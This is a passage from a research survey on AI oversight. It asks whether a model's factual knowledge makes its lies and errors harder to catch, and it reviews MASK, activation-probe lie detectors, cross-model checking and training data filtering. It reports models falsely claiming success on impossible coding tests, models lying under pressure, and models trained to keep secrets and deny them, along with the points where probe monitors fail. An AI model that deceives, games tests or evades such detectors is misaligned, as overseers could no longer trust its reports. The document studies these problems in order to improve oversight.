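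Developers publish results from similar tests in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. The rates Bowkis and colleagues cite, 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, come from these reports. The two rates don't show which model was more honest, because the first counts attempts to cheat, which a model may admit, and the second counts false claims of success, which a model can make without doing any work.

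The person who scores such a test knows beforehand that no honest solution exists, so he can count any report of success as false without reading the code or knowing more about programming than the model does. Because both rates come from tests of this kind, they measure how often a model misbehaves rather than how often an overseer would notice.

A customer who asks a model for a program usually doesn't know whether the task is possible. If the model reports that every test passed, he may see nothing wrong until he tries a case the tests left out. He can do that without reading code, for example by entering numbers whose sum he knows. Someone who asks for a summary of the law has no comparable way to test it except by relying on it in court.

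## Tests that read, compare or remove a model's knowledge

A person who can't check a model's legal summary against the law may still be able to test it by rephrasing the question or asking another model. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for signs that it represents its answer as false. Some researchers have trained models without particular kinds of knowledge, which is the most direct way to find out how that knowledge affects a model's behavior.

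### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A model that learns more facts will score higher on most tests of truthfulness, even if it is as willing to lie as before. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's willingness to lie from its factual knowledge, using 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a factual question, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

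A prompt first gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In separate conversations, the researchers neutrally ask it for the fact three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the truth.

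MASK counts a model as honest but inaccurate if it states the old Rule 801 both under pressure and when asked neutrally. The model has lied if it describes the amendment when asked neutrally but gives the old rule to a man who hopes to keep the statement out of evidence.

Under pressure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of examples and Grok 2 in 63%, with eight other leading models in between. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

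Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring. MASK counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief about a claim, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 60 claims in 100 and a large one about 90, and each lies on half of those. The small model tells 30 lies and the large one 45. Greater knowledge would then increase the number of lies without making the model more willing to lie.

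More recent results don't fit a simple trend. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top-scoring models avoid lying about 96% of the time. But between 25% and 35% of responses are evasive or show no consistent belief, so a high score doesn't mean that the model nearly always told the truth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first. It had learned the same facts in both cases, so the difference came from something other than knowledge.

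A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, compares the leaderboard with three tests of capability. Honesty rose with scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles (correlation 0.52), and on LiveBench, a broad set of tasks (0.47). The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, which depends more on specialist knowledge, was only 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. The intervals overlap, so the order of the three correlations may be due to chance. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most followed the original trend or fell below it. Two were much more honest than the trend predicted and were also among the most accurate, so a model can evidently know a lot without lying more.

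MASK measures how often models lie, but no overseer judged the statements, so it doesn't measure how often lies are noticed. It also leaves out lies of omission. The man with the hearsay question could easily adapt its method. He could ask again in a new conversation, without revealing which answer he wants, and compare the answers. Like cross-examination, this would not reveal an honest error, and it would also fail if the model lied in both conversations.

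### Looking for lies in the activations

A model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe, like the one Wen and colleagues used, turns such a list into a score. The simplest kind calculates

probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are weights that the probe learns from examples of lies and honest statements. The researchers then choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm. Someone using it doesn't need to know whether the statement is true.

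In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell showed that classifiers could separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained on simple facts also worked in more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. Their probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging responses, and after they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73%.

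Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They instructed each model to lie about trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This is evidence against the idea that lies become harder to detect as models learn more, at least for an overseer who can read activations.

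The models in that test lied because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to keep secrets. One had learned that its user was female. It used feminine forms when it translated a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to represent the sky as green, in which case it isn't lying. To confirm that the models held the beliefs they were hiding, the researchers kept only responses in which the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning.

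| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 85% | 52% |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The percentages are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements correctly accepted, so guessing would score 50%. A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained liars. That score overstates its accuracy, because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the liar's belief.

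The probe in the first row was somewhat more useful than 52% suggests. It scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement about 75% of the time, but the alarm threshold no longer suited the scores. In practice, though, an overseer has to choose a threshold before knowing which statements are lies.

The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave models the secret about gender in a prompt instead of training them to keep it, the first and third detectors still did poorly, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 85%. Training seems to have weakened that probe, but the other two detectors had trouble with this kind of secret however the model acquired it.

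A probe can also learn the wrong thing from its labels. Similarly, a model trained to reveal its latent knowledge may instead learn to report what people would believe.

### A lie detector inside training

During training, developers could use a probe to decide which answers an expert should review. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In their main dataset, the model's instructions include a sensitive fact, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and the model can disclose it or deceive the user about it.

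The probe checks one truthful and one deceptive reply to each question. An expensive rater scores any reply the probe flags, and a cheap rater scores the rest. Both raters are simulated by formulas, which give the truth a score of 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. If two replies have scores *a* and *b*, the first is marked as preferred in the training data with probability e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). An unflagged lie is therefore preferred to the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time.

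If the probe catches 60% of lies, the truth still scores higher in about 64% of all comparisons. But a reward model that learns to recognise the lies the probe misses will score those lies above the truth, and training will push the model towards them. So the researchers needed a probe that missed very few lies.

With a probe that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of replies after training that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The drop was due partly to better detection and partly to the larger models being less deceptive before the reinforcement learning began.

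The cheap rater was equally easy to fool at every model size. A real non-expert might accept more lies from a larger model that argues better, which this experiment couldn't detect. The truth was also always in the prompt, so the raters' disadvantage was more like lacking access to information than lacking background knowledge.

The method produced many false alarms when the probe's training examples differed from the answers it judged. One probe, trained on MASK, read the activations of Qwen models on replies written by people or other models. When set to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the truthful replies. In another test, a probe trained on replies from other sources was set to catch nearly all lies. It flagged over half of the truthful replies that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself.

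False alarms matter most when lies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of honest answers. It flags 45 lies and 285 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in seven is a lie. An overseer who knew the subject could tell which ones were lies, but a non-expert would have to investigate all 330 without knowing the facts needed to judge them.

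Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried rejecting every flagged reply without consulting the expensive rater. This left about as little undetected deception as the standard method, even with many false alarms. An overseer can therefore use a probe to discourage lying in training without knowing which alarms are correct. However, rejecting a true answer doesn't help someone who needs one now.

### Asking the model to check itself

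Models can sometimes recognise their honest errors, which lie detectors aren't designed to find. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its own errors. An overseer therefore learns much more from a rejection than from an approval. About 84% of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong. Of those it approved, 18% were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers.

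The researchers also asked Gemma to judge wrong answers that it hadn't written. They scored its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones using a measure from signal detection theory. Gemma scored 5.08 when the wrong answers had nothing to do with the question, 2.57 when they were highly plausible, and only 1.67 on its own answers.

This fits the idea that more plausible errors are harder to catch. The model's low score on its own answers has another likely cause. A model tends to make errors on questions where it lacks the right fact, and it needs that fact to spot the error.

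Gemma's activations contained somewhat more information than its replies. A probe that read them just after Gemma finished an answer, before anyone asked for a check, could predict fairly well which errors Gemma would later flag. The probe was not much better than chance at predicting which errors Gemma could correct (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing), and Gemma's stated confidence and the probabilities it gave its answers did not help predict this. When Gemma tried every question again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

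### Asking a different model

A second model may know the fact that the first one lacks. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprised one model is by another's answer. In their example, Llama gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model assigns that answer a low probability. Their main measure is

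surprise = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the checking model gives each token of the answer. If the answer is one token and the checker gives it a probability of 2%, the surprise is 50. At 90%, it is about 1.1.

On MMLU, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. Stronger checkers did not do better, and the accuracy gap between the two models had almost no correlation with how well the measure worked (0.12). Some of the best results came from pairs of similar size from different companies, such as OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B (90%).

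A stronger checker did help on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (correlation 0.63). Pairs of models with a large accuracy gap averaged 78%, and those with a small gap averaged 59%. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a checker with different training is enough on MMLU, because models from different families make different mistakes, but that open-ended recall requires a checker with knowledge the first model lacks. The format may also matter, since an MMLU question lists the right answer among its options.

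The TriviaQA result is fairly direct evidence that the *checker's* knowledge affects how many errors it can find. It doesn't show that greater knowledge in the first model makes errors harder to find. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The checker was also never the less accurate of the two, so the experiment didn't test the usual situation of a non-expert, who knows less than the model being checked.

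Checking one model with another works only if they make different mistakes, and this may become less true as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this with

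similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 81% of the questions. Both will be wrong on about 10 and choose the same wrong option on about three, so comparing their answers would reveal about 97 of the first model's 100 errors. If they instead agree on 90% of the questions and give the same wrong answer to 50, their similarity after adjusting for chance agreement is about 0.46, and the comparison misses half of the first model's errors.

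Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. The researchers don't know why, but question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

Nine model judges, marking other models' answers without an answer key, also gave higher scores to models that made the same mistakes as they did. This preference remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

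Gorbett and Jana's method would also fail on errors that both models share. If both had learned the law before the amendment to Rule 801, the second model would not assign a low probability to an answer that stated the old rule.

A less capable overseer can still know things that a stronger model doesn't. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones. They looked at test questions that the small model got right but the larger one got wrong even after training on correct labels for other questions. A larger model trained on the small model's labels got 42% of these right, so it had learned something from the small model that the correct labels had not taught it.

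### Training a model without the facts

In all of these tests, the more knowledgeable models also differ from the less knowledgeable ones in other ways. Several projects have come closer to isolating the effect of knowledge by changing what a model learns in training.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models knew much less about that subject, with no noticeable loss of ability in others, and the gap was hard to close with further training. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt.

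Removing whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens related to medicine, so a biography that mentions an illness could lose the medical words and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, this damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents did. Their largest filtered model was about as good with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

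Limited memory language models, which Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, move facts into an external database instead of deleting them. During training, the model learns to query the database for facts such as a person's date of birth, and it isn't rewarded for memorising the values returned. It keeps its general language ability, and with the database it matched considerably larger models on standard tests. Anyone who can edit the database can change or delete a fact without retraining the model.

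Replacing names in the training text with placeholders would remove another kind of knowledge. A model could still learn how an appeal works and how to argue from a precedent, but not which court decided which case.

The three projects tested what models knew and could do. They show that researchers can separate factual knowledge from other abilities to a useful degree. But none measured how often people or other models caught the tested models' errors, so they don't establish whether factual knowledge makes misbehavior harder to detect.

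The missing experiment would be fairly simple to add. Researchers could give laypeople medical answers from an ordinary model and from one trained without medical text, and record how many wrong answers the laypeople accept from each. They could then instruct both models to defend the same wrong answers, so that only the share of errors laypeople catch can differ. If laypeople caught fewer of the ordinary model's errors, its medical knowledge would be the likely cause.

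Even this comparison would not fully isolate the effect of knowledge, because a model that has never seen medical text also lacks medical vocabulary. Its errors might be easy to catch just because it doesn't sound like a doctor. A limited memory model would avoid much of this problem, because the researchers could run the same model with and without the relevant database entries, leaving its writing and reasoning unchanged. They could also tell it in both cases which false answer to defend.

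### When a model needs the knowledge

Even if removing facts made errors easier to catch, developers might have good reasons to keep those facts. A model may need to know about a subject to handle it properly. A model with no medical knowledge can't warn a patient that two drugs are dangerous together, and it may not recognise a question about them as risky.

How much knowledge a model needs depends on the task. Rathi and Radford found that developers could still train their filtered models to respond appropriately to medical questions. To learn to refuse these questions, a model must recognise that they are about medicine, which takes far less knowledge than answering them with advice.

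Oversight also needs well-informed models, since the results on TriviaQA suggest that a checker with the same gaps as the answering model would often miss its mistakes. Developers could keep the knowledge in the checker and remove it from the answering model, but the answering model would then make more honest errors for the checker to find. With a shared database, the man could see which entry the answer relied on, and both models could look up the current text of Rule 801, provided someone had updated its entry on December 1.
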